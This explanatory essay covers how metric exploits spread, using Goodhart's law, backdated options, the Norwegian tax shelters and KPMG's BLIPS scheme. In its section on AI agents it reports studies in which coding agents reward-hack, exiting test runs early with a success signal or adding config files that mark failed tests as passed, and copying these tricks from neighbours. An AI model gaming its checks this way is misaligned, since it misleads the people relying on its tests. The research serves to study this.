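# How exploits of a metric spread: copying, intermediaries and shared tools

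## What is a metric exploit, and what does it mean for one to spread?

A metric exploit is a repeatable way to score well on a measure without delivering what the measure stands for. Teachers use one when they drill pupils on last year's test questions, and companies use one when they rush a sale through before the quarter ends to make their accounts look better. An exploit usually does little harm when one person uses it, but the measure can become meaningless when most of a population does, so it matters how an exploit spreads from its first user to everyone else.

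### Metrics, goals and exploits

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use "regulator" to mean anyone who tries to steer a system. The regulator has a goal but cannot observe it fully, so they act on a number instead. Any number that describes the state of the world is a measure, and it becomes a metric once somebody uses it to make decisions. A number that stands in for a goal in this way is also commonly called a "proxy". In the paper's simplest case, the regulator picks a cut-off and admits whatever scores above it.

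That simplest case includes many legal rules. A legislature may want people to pay tax according to their means. Officials can't see a person's means, so the law lists which receipts count and which expenses can be deducted, and bases the tax on the result. Taxable income is a metric in the full sense, because the law uses it to measure something in order to treat people differently. A taxpayer who works fewer hours isn't exploiting the metric, because their means fall along with their taxable income. But a taxpayer who arranges to receive the same money under a label that the law taxes more lightly lowers only the metric, which is an exploit whether or not it is legal.

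Some gap between metric and goal is almost unavoidable. *Building less-flawed metrics* attributes part of this gap to convenience. Its example is the h-index, a score for scientists based on citation counts, whose inventor stressed how easily anyone could compute it. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, adds timing as a cause, since a journal has to accept or reject a paper before anyone can know whether other researchers can repeat the result.

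Suppose a manufacturer buys parts from 200 suppliers and needs them soon enough to keep its assembly line running. It rates each supplier by the share of orders that arrive on or before the promised date, and sends more work to suppliers with better ratings. One supplier, Alder, ships 100 orders a month and delivers 70 on time. A clerk at Alder notices that the rating system uses the *latest* promised date on file, which suppliers can edit. The clerk starts postponing the date whenever an order is running late. Alder's score rises to 100%, but its trucks arrive when they did before, and the assembly line still waits for 30 orders a month.

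Buying another truck would have raised Alder's score and served the goal, but moving the date only raises the score. Whether the edit counts as an exploit depends on the goal, since a manufacturer that only wanted fair warning of delays might welcome an updated date. An exploit does not require bad intent. The clerk may think of the edit as tidy record-keeping, and *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) allows for agents who stumble into a metric's flaw as well as agents who exploit it on purpose.

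### Goodhart's law and the adversarial case

What happens to a measure under this sort of pressure is usually called Goodhart's law, a term that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money in order to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account posted on a blog, that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

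Goodhart turned the observation into a law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the next year. He proposed that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His paper, which he reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, was about Britain's troubled experience with a new monetary policy after 1971. Goodhart says he meant the line as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is much blunter than the original, which claimed only a tendency.

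Both wordings leave open who breaks the relationship between metric and goal, and how. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, three of which can operate without an opponent. First, a high score is partly luck, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for luck. Second, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range may fail at the extremes. Third, the regulator's intervention can itself break the relationship.

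Manheim and Garrabrant call the remaining mechanism adversarial, and it is the one that matters for exploits. Here an agent (a person, firm or program that acts for itself) has goals that differ from the regulator's, and its actions cause the collapse. Sometimes the agent knows that the regulator will select on the metric and prepares for that. In other cases the regulator creates the motive by attaching a reward to the metric. They call this the cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

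Their model of the cobra effect fits Alder closely. In it, the metric has an additional cause that stayed constant, or that nobody observed, when the regulator chose the metric, and the agent finds that cause and changes it. At Alder that cause was the promised date. While suppliers left the dates alone, a late mark could only come from a late truck, so the manufacturer had no reason to monitor the dates.

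People often leave out the part of Goodhart's account which says that authorities like to show they are meeting their own targets, and may go easy on manipulation that helps them do so. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on supplier scores is unlikely to ask many questions about Alder's improvement.

Continuing to use a metric after agents have learned to work against it may be useless or even harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In their proofs, which form applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between metric and goal occur. If these are common enough, optimizing the metric can be counterproductive. The manufacturer could face either form. If date-moving is unrelated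 to suppliers' speed, the rating merely stops helping the manufacturer choose. But slow suppliers have more late orders to hide, so they have more reason to move dates, and a manufacturer that keeps sending work to the top-rated suppliers may get its parts later than if it had chosen suppliers at random.

### AI agents and reward hacking

Software can now take Alder's role. An AI agent is a program built around a language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes such agents as planning, using tools and acting with little human direction.

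Reward hacking occurs when an AI system exploits a flaw in the check that scores its work. For an agent that writes code, the goal is a program that solves the problem, and the check is often a set of automated tests. One of the hacks in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) is a program that ends the test run with a success signal before any failure is recorded.

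### Four routes, and the traces they leave

An exploit spreads when its adoption share rises. The adoption share is the fraction of those who could use the exploit who are using it at a given time. When only Alder uses it, the share is 1 in 200. If 80 suppliers are moving their dates two years later, the share is 40%. How did the other 79 come to do it?

Some firms copied Alder. A dispatcher at a nearby firm heard about the edit from Alder's clerk over lunch and tried it the following week. Other firms bought the method from a consultant, who had worked it out from Alder's figures and sold it as a delivery improvement program. A third group got it through their scheduling software, when the vendor added a feature, on by default, that extends the promised date of any order at risk. Some of these firms may not know they are doing it. Some clerks who had never heard of Alder read the same manual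 and noticed the same flaw.

The adoption share is 40% however the 80 adopters divide among these routes, but the pattern of who adopts and when differs by route. Copying follows social ties, so new users tend to be contacts of existing users and to adopt after them. A consultant's customers may have no contact with one another, but they are all on the same client list. Software produces a jump in adoption on the day of a release, among firms that installed that version, in towns and trades that otherwise have little in common. Independent discoveries are scattered.

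One set of experiments on AI agents shows both how useful these traces are and how easily they mislead. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and planted a cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is the trace of copying, and it is cleaner than any that data on firms could provide, because the agents did not choose their neighbors. Firms choose their contacts, often because they resemble each other, and two similar firms under similar pressure may adopt the same exploit without either learning it from the other.

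Another experiment, on teams that shared a record of everyone's work, is harder to classify. In the first round the record was empty, so there was nobody to copy, yet 133 of 408 agents cheated. Vaid traced the high rate to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence contained no method, so each agent still had to discover its own way to cheat, but all of them had been prompted to look for one. A letter from the manufacturer announcing that next year's contracts will depend on the score alone could have the same effect on suppliers. Dozens of clerks would go through the manual in the same month, and the resulting burst of adoption would look much like the effect of a software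 release.

The exact form of an exploit can help distinguish such cases. Hu and colleagues trained four language models on documents about a testing environment, then rewarded them for passing its tests. All four learned to cheat, but two mostly used the early shutdown, while another mostly added a configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passed. Such a preference can point to an exploit's source, much as a misprint can show which edition someone copied from. Among the suppliers, the software's users might all move their dates by exactly two days, and the consultant's clients might all enter "customer request" as the reason.

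The absence of copied wording or code is much weaker evidence that users found an exploit independently, because an idea can pass from one user to another without its wording. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copied code, every agent that cheated wrote original code.

In practice, one route can lead to another. The consultant may have learned the trick from a friend, and the software vendor from the consultant. Trying to tell the routes apart is still worthwhile because they call for different responses. Catching Alder's clerk in the first week might have spared the manufacturer most of the copying, but it would not have stopped the clerks who were going to find the flaw on their own.

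An exploit can also become more common without anybody learning it. Braganza treats a score as the equivalent of fitness in evolution, so practices that score well survive and multiply, both because others imitate them and because the organizations that already use them grow. He cites a model of science by Smaldino and McElreath in which careless methods come to dominate because they yield more publications, even though no researcher changes methods in response to incentives. In the supplier case, suppliers that move dates win more orders and open branches that inherit their habits, while some honest firms lose the contract. The adoption share rises even if no existing supplier changes its behavior.

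### Wide use and proxy collapse

Proxy collapse is the point where a good score carries little or no information about the goal. An exploit can have a high adoption share while the metric is still far from that point.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, describe a case in which everybody manipulates a score without making it less accurate. A statistician fits a formula to honest past data and publishes it, and future applicants can then inflate their figures at a known cost. In the simplest version, the formula gives a single figure a weight β, and inflating that figure by an amount *a* costs the applicant *ca*²/2, where *c* sets how costly manipulation is. Each applicant gains β*a* in predicted score, so the best choice is *a* = β/*c*, whatever the true figure is. Every prediction is therefore too high by the same amount, β²/*c*. The statistician subtracts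 that amount from the formula's constant term, and the predictions are as good as they were on honest data.

So the adoption share is 100% and there is no collapse. Much is wasted, since each applicant spends β²/2*c* on an advantage that the correction cancels. An applicant who stopped alone would be worse off, because the correction would push an honest figure below its true value. The result depends heavily on the cost being known and the same for all. The correction is harder when manipulators differ, and Hennessy and Goodhart point to work by Frankel and Kartik in which such differences make it impossible to remove the bias completely.

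Alder's trick moves the promised date of each late order as far as needed, which takes any supplier to 100% however slow its trucks are. Once all 200 suppliers do this, their ratings are identical, and the manufacturer can't recover the old ratings unless the system has kept the original dates. If every supplier instead added exactly three days to every promised date, the manufacturer could recover the old ratings by subtracting three days.

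Collapse can also come early, when few suppliers have adopted the exploit. Suppose that only five of the 200 suppliers are never late, and that five others move their dates. The adoption share is only 2.5%, but a manufacturer that gives its contracts to suppliers with perfect scores picks one that moves its dates half the time. The ratings lower down the list are as good as before. How much information a score loses therefore depends on how many suppliers adopt the exploit, which ones do, and which part of the ranking people use.

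## Do people and firms copy exploits from those around them?

An exploit that clusters among relatives, friends or business partners may not have spread by copying. Suppose two sisters each own a small company, and both start paying themselves in a way that lowers their tax bill. One may have told the other, but they probably also have similar incomes and attitudes to money, so each could have had the idea alone.

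The usual remedy is to compare people who match on everything in the data, such as age, income and education, and check whether those with an adopter nearby still adopt more often. This comparison doesn't account for unrecorded traits. A stronger test needs an event that gave some people's contacts a reason to use the exploit but did not affect the people themselves. If those people then adopt the exploit more often, their contacts are the likely cause. Vaid created such an event by planting a cheater in each network of AI agents. Researchers who study taxpayers usually have to find an event that has already happened, and a Norwegian tax reform provided one.

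### Norwegian shareholders and their relatives

Before 2006, a Norwegian who owned shares in a company paid no tax on the dividends. In June 2004 parliament approved a 28% tax on individuals' income from shares, including dividends, with an allowance for a risk-free return. The tax would start on January 1, 2006. Companies that owned shares in other companies would be exempt, so an individual could defer the tax by owning the business through a holding company. The dividends would reach the holding company untaxed, and the owner would owe tax only when they took the money out, perhaps many years later.

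Moving existing shares into a holding company would normally have triggered tax on any gain in their value. The government waived this tax for transfers during 2005, under Transition Rule E. Alstadsæter, Kopczuk and Telle (2018), in *Social Networks and Tax Avoidance*, call the resulting companies tax shelters, because their main purpose seems to have been to defer tax. This exploit was mild, since it was legal and lawmakers had deliberately allowed it because they wanted to put individual investors on the same footing as corporate ones. That helps a study of copying, because nobody had a reason to hide a shelter, and official registers show who set one up and on which day.

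Norwegians set up 16,483 of these holding companies during 2005. Among the shareholders in the study, about 1% had one by November 1, 3% by December 1, and just over 8% by the end of the year, when the offer expired. A deadline can produce this kind of late rise without any copying, though the rise can look like contagion.

The researchers linked each shareholder to relatives ranging from parents and children to cousins and in-laws. Shareholders with a relative who had adopted before November 1 were 5.9 percentage points more likely than others to adopt eventually. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits left the gap unchanged, but also adjusting for income, wealth and dividends cut it to 3.8 points. So roughly a third of the gap arose because relatives tend to have similar finances. The rest could reflect copying or similarities between relatives that no register records.

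Alstadsæter and her colleagues separated the two by using a cutoff in the rule. The final version, which parliament approved in June 2005, required the holding company to own at least 10% of the business. Someone with a 10.5% stake could set up a shelter alone, while someone with 9.5% had to buy more shares or team up with another owner. The study used people's stakes from 2004, before anyone had proposed the 10% limit, so nobody could have adjusted their stake to meet it, and people just above and just below the line should have been much alike in other ways. Being just above the line raised a person's own take-up by about 4 percentage points, from a base of about 10.5%.

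To test for copying, the researchers compared the relatives of owners just above and just below the threshold. The cousin of someone with a 10.5% stake has no more reason to want a shelter than the cousin of someone with 9.5%, so if the first cousin adopts one more often, the practice has probably spread through the family. A brother and sister with identical stakes in the family firm would always be on the same side of the threshold, so the researchers excluded pairs who owned shares in the same company. They also excluded stakes that were exact fractions, such as one tenth, because companies that divide their shares equally differ from other companies in the age of their owners and in other respects.

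Relatives of people just above the line adopted more often than relatives of people just below it. Among those whose relative held between 5% and 15%, the difference was 2.8 percentage points when the calculation allowed take-up to rise gradually with the size of the stake, and 0.9 points in a simple comparison of the two sides. Narrower bands mostly gave estimates between 1.5 and 4 points. In the narrowest band, from 9.5% to 10.5%, one method gave 3.4 points and the other slightly less than zero. The evidence that relatives affected one another is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of effect.

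The cutoff mattered most to people who had received dividends in 2004 and so had the most tax to save, but the relatives who followed them had mostly received none. In that group, having a relative just above the line raised take-up by about 4 percentage points, roughly doubling it. These people had little to gain, and so little reason to study the rule on their own. The researchers think they either hadn't known about the shelter or had thought it too much trouble until a relative who understood the process made it easier.

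The timing of adoption also suggests that shareholders copied their relatives. In each of the last eight weeks of the year, shareholders were more likely to adopt if a relative had done so a week earlier, and adjusting for wealth and other traits barely changed this. Lifelong similarities between relatives don't easily explain why they act within a week of each other, although a newspaper article they both read might. The cutoff gave some support too. By one estimate, having a relative just above it led shareholders to adopt as much as 20 days earlier, but a simpler method mostly found no clear effect.

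Crossing the line produced about 4 extra adopters per 100 shareholders, and nearly 3 extra per 100 among their shareholding relatives. If only adopters influenced their relatives, each extra adopter would have had to lead about seven in ten of those relatives to adopt, which is hard to believe. Chance may explain part of this, since both estimates are imprecise, and among people who had received dividends the same calculation gives about one in three. But people can also pass on an idea without using it. Someone who finds out that they qualify may look into the shelter, decide against it and still mention it to relatives. Alstadsæter and her colleagues allow for this possibility, which would make an exploit harder to trace because someone who passed it on may never have used it.

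The Norwegian researchers cite an Austrian study by Frimmel, Halla and Paetzold, who could compare the commuting distances that taxpayers claimed with the real ones. The study found that false claims also run in families, even though relatives might be less open about fraud than about a legal shelter.

### Backdated options and shared directors

Firms can also pass on an exploit that they keep secret from the public. The best-known case involves stock options, which give a manager the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Companies usually set this price to the market price on the day they grant the option, so the manager profits only if the shares rise afterwards. The reported grant date therefore works as a metric that is supposed to show the option had no built-in profit when the manager received it.

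Because the company fills in the date on an option grant, it can backdate the grant to a day when its share price was lower. Suppose its shares trade at $20 on March 3 and at $30 on March 28. The board grants options on March 28 but dates them March 3. The manager can then buy a share worth $30 for $20, a gain of $10 per option on the first day, while the records show an ordinary grant at the market price. Backdating was possible on a large scale until a filing rule made companies report grants promptly.

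A single well-timed option grant can be luck, but too many of them suggest manipulation. *Lucky Directors*, a study of options that public companies granted to their outside directors between 1996 and 2005, found that 9% of the grants fell on a day when the share price was at its low for the month. It estimates that about 800 of these grants, at about 460 firms, were deliberately timed.

In *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009) found that a firm was more likely to start backdating options if one of its directors also served on the board of a firm that had already done it. The increase was about a third of the average probability of backdating in their sample. If that average had been 6%, for example, a shared director would have added about 2 percentage points.

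Directors could plausibly have spread backdating between firms, because the board decides executives' pay and when they receive their options. Directors also had something to gain, and a firm was more likely to start backdating if its directors were receiving options at the same time. The other firm had backdated first, so the result can't simply reflect directors taking the idea there from the new firm.

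In a summary of the study, Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby add that firms probably didn't each come up with the practice independently, because they didn't disclose it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because secrecy makes it hard to copy a stranger but doesn't stop anyone from having the same idea. Writing an earlier date on a form takes no more ingenuity than moving a delivery date, as Alder's clerk did.

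The larger problem is that firms choose their directors. The Norwegian study could compare people on either side of an arbitrary line, but no such line determined who sat on which board. A chief executive who wants directors who don't ask questions may recruit them from boards where nobody does. Firms that share directors would then be more likely to backdate even if no director ever mentioned it. Bizjak and his colleagues found that firms were more likely to start backdating if they had volatile share prices, younger chief executives, or chief executives with large holdings of shares and options. They could measure those traits, but company data don't record a relaxed attitude to rules.

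Shared incentives could also make linked firms start at about the same time. *Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) reports that a given firm timed its grants when doing so was most profitable, not out of habit. Two firms in the same industry, whose shares rise and fall together, would be tempted in the same months.

Finally, a shared director may be a proxy for some other connection. Firms that shared an auditor or a location with backdaters were also more likely to start backdating, and *How Do Accounting Practices Spread* reports that sharing a law firm with a backdater raised the odds further. So the evidence that backdating followed business connections is fairly good, but it is much less clear that directors spread it.

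### A tax credit and its neighborhoods

People who move house offer another way to separate copying from similarity, because their surroundings change while much else about them stays the same. Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, used such moves to study the earned income tax credit, a US federal payment to working people on low incomes. The credit rises with a family's earnings up to a certain level, stays at its maximum over a range of earnings and then shrinks as earnings rise further. Self-employed people owe other taxes on each dollar they report, so they usually gain most by reporting the lowest income that earns the full credit.

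Employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority, so workers have little room to adjust them. Self-employed people report their own income, and the authority often has nothing to check it against. In some parts of the country, many of them reported almost exactly the income that earned the full credit. Few did in other parts, although the federal schedule was the same everywhere. Chetty and his colleagues treated the local share of such reports as a measure of how well people there understood the credit.

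Residents of different areas differ in many ways, so a map of these shares can't show copying. But when people moved to an area where the practice was more common, their reported incomes shifted toward the best figure and their credits grew. People who moved to areas where it was less common didn't shift back. Learning would produce this asymmetry, because people who move still know how the credit works. If the practice had depended on local conditions, such as lax enforcement or the kind of work available, reported incomes should have shifted back when people left the area.

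People choose where to move, and a move may come with a change of job, but it is hard to think of a difference between movers that would produce a change in one direction only. The study also measured places and did not track conversations, so a newcomer could have learned from a neighbor or from a local tax preparer.

The same knowledge also affected honest behavior. The birth of a first child makes a family eligible for a much larger credit. After a birth, wage earners in well-informed areas changed their actual earnings to get more of the credit, often by earning more, and they did so much more than wage earners in other areas. Encouraging work is one of the credit's purposes. People learned from their surroundings how the schedule worked, and whether they used that knowledge to exploit the metric depended partly on whether they could choose what to report.

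### Copying success without meaning to cheat

The taxpayers in these studies wanted a lower bill or a larger payment. But an exploit can also spread when people copy a successful colleague without knowing which of the colleague's habits produced the success. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents the model of this process that Braganza cites. In the model, the goal is true discoveries, the metric is the number of publications, and none of the scientists cheats.

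The model contains 100 laboratories. Each has a *power* *W*, its chance of detecting a real effect, and an *effort* *e* between 1 and 100, which represents the care it takes to avoid false alarms. Care takes time, so a lab's probability of starting a study in each time step falls with effort and equals 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. Its false positive rate, the chance of finding an effect that isn't there, is *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

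The table uses these formulas to show what a careless lab gains. It covers three labs that each have a power of 0.8 and test only new hypotheses. Every lab in the model starts with the effort in the first row.

| Effort | Studies started in 100 steps | False positive rate | Publications | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
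| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. Some of this advantage comes from working faster, but most comes from false alarms, which count as much as real discoveries.

After each step, the model draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one that has earned the most credit from publications founds a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, with a 1% chance of a small random change in effort. This represents students who start their own groups and use the methods they learned. Smaldino and McElreath ran the model for a million steps, 50 times for each group of settings. Effort fell toward its minimum, and false results came to dominate the literature. When they fixed effort and let power change instead, power rose until every study gave a positive result.

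In the model, repeating published studies did not stop the decline in effort, even under assumptions that favored replication. Journals published every replication, a replication earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the finding had earned. Labs raised the share of their studies devoted to replication from 1% to about 8%, but effort collapsed anyway. When half of all studies had to be replications, effort fell more slowly but still fell to the minimum.

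To find out why, they used a simpler version of the model with only careful labs (effort 75) and careless labs (effort 15). With enough replication, the careful labs earned more on average, but the highest totals belonged to careless labs that were never caught. The lab with the highest total in each sample is the one that reproduces, so these few labs influence what spreads more than the average does. An audit can therefore make an exploit worse than careful work on average and still leave it common among the people whom everyone else imitates.

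The result depends on the model's assumptions. One that favors the result is that statistical power doesn't depend on effort, so a careless lab finds real effects as often as a careful one and loses nothing by rushing. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that greater rigor would normally affect true positives as well as false ones. *The natural selection of good science* (2020), a later adaptation of the model, lets effort affect both. The original model also rewards labs almost entirely for the number of papers they publish. Smaldino and McElreath say that careful methods may survive in fields where the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues count for enough.

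Smaldino and McElreath's evidence from real science is also less decisive than their model. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure showed no trend, even though methodologists had complained about low power since 1962. That fits a system that rewards weak methods, but the data don't show the steady decline that occurs in the model. Perhaps the decline had already happened by 1960, or perhaps small studies were cheaper all along. Smaldino and McElreath say that data of this kind can't establish the process, which is why they built a model.

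In the model, methods pass only from a parent lab to its offspring, which is slow. Real scientists can also adopt the methods of successful strangers, and Smaldino and McElreath expect this to speed up the decline.

### What models miss when everyone acts alone

Most formal work on gaming leaves copying out. Researchers in strategic classification study rules, such as a bank's test for loans, that accept or reject people who can alter what the rule measures. In the standard model, each applicant knows the rule, weighs the benefit of acceptance against the money and effort it takes to change their figures, and picks the best option. An applicant's behavior therefore depends only on the rule and their own starting finances, not on what other applicants do.

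Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, replace this assumption with imitation. In their model, an applicant can see some of the people whom the rule accepts, usually those similar to the applicant. The applicant changes their own figures to resemble one of these people if acceptance is worth the effort or expense. An applicant who sees nobody to imitate changes nothing. Two people with identical finances may therefore behave differently because they know different people. Lv and colleagues point out in one of their propositions that no formula using only the rule and the applicant's own figures can describe this behavior.

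They then measured how much the omission matters, using six real datasets on subjects such as credit, income and spam, and one artificial dataset of mobile payments. They trained one set of classifiers to expect independent gaming and another to expect imitation, and let simulated applicants respond. When the applicants imitated one another, the first set typically lost 2–4% in accuracy. The loss was about half as large when applicants chose between the two behaviors at random. The gap was much wider on the payments data, where the first set got 76% of decisions right and the second got 86%.

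These results show what would happen if people imitated in this way, not whether they do. The model also covers only one step of copying. Its applicants try to look like people whom the rule accepted on their unaltered figures, so nobody learns an exploit from someone already using it or passes it on. The model therefore represents behavior as depending on contacts, but it doesn't describe how an exploit spreads through a population.

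The standard assumption that everyone knows the rules and acts on them also fits poorly with what taxpayers do. Take-up of the Norwegian shelter leveled off at around 20% among people with large enough stakes, though the assumption implies that nearly everyone who could gain from a shelter would set one up. Alstadsæter and her colleagues also cite a Danish audit experiment in which only about 40% of the taxpayers who could cheat did so. Honesty and inconvenience explain some of this, but the family effects suggest that some people didn't use the exploit because they hadn't heard of it or didn't know how.

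While an exploit is still spreading, no single adjustment can correct everyone's scores. The correction that Hennessy and Goodhart describe takes the same amount off every score, so it works only if everyone inflates equally. Suppose a trick adds 10 points, but only the 30% of applicants who have heard of it use it. The average score is then 3 points too high. If the statistician subtracts 3 points from everyone, the applicants who use the trick still score 7 points too high, and the other applicants score 3 points too low. Subtracting 10 points would correct the first group's scores but leave the other applicants 10 points too low. Each attempt also gives applicants who haven't heard of the trick another reason to find out about it.

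## What do promoters, advisers and sellers of gaming services add?

A consultant who sells a tax shelter earns a fee from each new user, and so has a reason to seek out people who have never heard of it and persuade those who hesitate. Someone who tells a cousin about the same shelter usually gains nothing by it. Fees can also fund the discovery of new exploits. Some are so expensive to work out that no single user would bother, so they come into use only if somebody can charge many users for the work.

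### One discovery, many clients

Suppose the manufacturer in the supplier example locks the promised dates, so that Alder's trick stops working. One flaw remains in how the rating software counts orders that arrive in several parts. Finding it and turning it into a routine any clerk can follow would take $60,000 worth of an expert's time. Exploiting it would bring each supplier $4,000 in extra profit. No supplier will spend $60,000 to gain $4,000, so the flaw stays unused. Twenty suppliers could split the bill and each still make a profit, but they compete with one another, and each would rather let the others pay.

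A consultant can pay the $60,000 once and sell the routine for $2,500. Setup costs the consultant $500 per client, so each sale leaves $2,000 and the consultant breaks even at 30 clients. With 40 clients, the consultant makes $20,000 and each client is $1,500 better off.

The same arithmetic explains why sellers sell so aggressively. A consultant who expects only 20 clients won't start, but one who already has 30 earns $2,000 from each additional sale and pays only to find the client and set up the routine.

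### A tax loss for sale

Sellers of exploits rarely publish their accounts, but a US Senate inquiry obtained the accounts and emails of one large seller, the accounting firm KPMG. *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes four tax products that KPMG sold to more than 350 people between 1997 and 2001. The Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure, or BLIPS, earned the most.

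US tax law lets people subtract investment losses from their gains. The reported loss is a metric meant to measure the money an investor actually lost. The BLIPS tax shelter produced a reported loss without a real one. The Senate staff explain it using the example of a client who has a $20 million gain to shelter.

The client set up a shell company and put in $1.4 million. A bank lent the company $50 million for seven years at 16% interest, about twice the market rate. In return for the high rate, the bank gave the company another $20 million at the start, which it called a loan premium. The company had to keep 101% of the combined $70 million on deposit as security, so the bank risked almost nothing and the company could invest very little.

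The company then put everything into a partnership with affiliates of Presidio, an investment firm run by two former KPMG tax partners, and the partnership took over the debt. The partnership converted most of the money into euros, under a contract to convert it back within 30 to 60 days, and made a few small currency bets. After two to six months the client withdrew, and the partnership repaid the bank, including the premium.

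Apart from fees and some small trading losses, the client had lost nothing. But on the tax return, the client claimed to have invested $21.4 million in the partnership, a figure that counted the $20 million premium and ignored the debt that came with it. The client then reported almost all of this supposed investment as lost, which cancelled the $20 million gain.

**Design and approval.** KPMG had a department that collected ideas for tax products, with a target of 150 new ideas in 2001. KPMG asked anyone submitting an idea how much revenue it could bring in. BLIPS entered this system in late 1998 as the replacement for a product called OPIS. OPIS had replaced an earlier product, FLIP, after KPMG's own experts found weaknesses in FLIP. A seller can therefore keep an exploit going by repairing it, which few users could do themselves.

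Nearly a dozen KPMG specialists discussed BLIPS in February 1999. According to Mark Watson, who was reviewing it, most of them left the meeting thinking the product was dead. The head of the tax practice had already complained that another month of review was "far too long". In May, Watson learned from Presidio that the chance of making a profit was remote and that the bank could veto investments. This was a serious problem, because a transaction with no purpose beyond saving tax doesn't produce a valid deduction. Watson drafted extra statements for the parties to make in support of the deduction. He wrote that he could "reluctantly live with" a favorable opinion on the product if the parties made those statements, and KPMG approved it that month. He later calculated that the currency trades would have to return 240% a year to break even.

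KPMG gave clients an opinion letter concluding that the tax loss was "more likely than not" to survive a challenge, which the firm defined as a chance of more than 50%. The law firm Sidley Austin Brown & Wood supplied a second letter for $50,000. KPMG told its staff to present the letters to buyers as protection against certain penalties if the authorities rejected the loss.

An opinion letter is a kind of metric, since it stands for the judgment of an independent expert who has looked at the client's case. But the two firms had swapped drafts, and their letters shared many nearly identical paragraphs. The lawyers often never spoke to the client. KPMG itself wrote the statement in its letter that the client had independently reviewed the economics and expected a reasonable profit. The first letter took months of argument, but later ones required changing little more than the client's name.

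Almost every client paid 7% of the tax loss they wanted, or $1.4 million for a $20 million loss. In a typical deal, KPMG received 1.25 of those 7 percentage points, the bank received another 1.25, and 2.75 went on management fees. KPMG estimated that a client would save 20% to 45% of the loss in tax, or $4 million to $9 million on a $20 million loss.

The KPMG partner who steered BLIPS through approval also led its marketing. A slide for sales staff rated the risk of BLIPS at about 10 out of 10. In early 2000 Philip Wiesner, who had overseen the technical review, asked partners in the reviewing group to put off work that earned no revenue and spend five months meeting their revenue goals.

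Most of the evidence of very aggressive selling concerns another product, SC2, which assigned a company's profits to a charity on paper. KPMG used a call center in Indiana to contact thousands of companies about it. Sales staff were advised to tell hesitant clients that places were running out. Fifty-eight companies bought it. KPMG also wrote a telephone script for BLIPS but may never have used it.

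Between October 1999 and October 2000, KPMG sold BLIPS to 186 people, who claimed losses of $4.4 billion. KPMG put its revenue from these sales at $53 million, though other evidence before the subcommittee suggested about $80 million. For the 169 buyers with usable records, the government lost $1.4 billion in tax, or about $8 million per buyer. In September 2000 the Internal Revenue Service identified BLIPS as a potentially abusive tax shelter and said that such losses were not deductible. KPMG then stopped selling it.

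KPMG denied being a promoter of tax shelters. It told the inquiry that it had presented these strategies under market and regulatory conditions that no longer existed, and that it no longer offered anything like them. The Senate staff disputed this, citing a list of more than 500 products that the firm still called active. Investigators tend to quote the worst emails they find, but such selection is less of a concern for the main figures, because KPMG supplied the number of clients and the IRS supplied the figure for claimed losses.

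It is harder to say how much tax the government would have collected if KPMG had not sold tax shelters. No client could have arranged a $50 million loan of this sort alone, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found signs that some buyers of KPMG's products had little interest in sheltering income until the firm approached them. But several competitors, including Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers, were also selling shelters, and some of KPMG's clients would presumably have gone to them.

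### Choosing an adviser or learning from one

Most advisers fill in forms and answer questions rather than sell a packaged scheme, and nobody records what they say. If the clients of one accountant all cheat, the accountant may have shown them how, or people who wanted to cheat may have picked an accountant who wouldn't object.

Italian tax returns can be used to separate these explanations because each return carries a code for the accountant who filed it. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2019), in *Tax Professionals*, matched the returns of 2.5 million sole proprietors in seven regions with audit files recording how much hidden income auditors found. About 97% of these taxpayers used an accountant. A later version, *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2020), covers 4.7 million taxpayers across the whole country.

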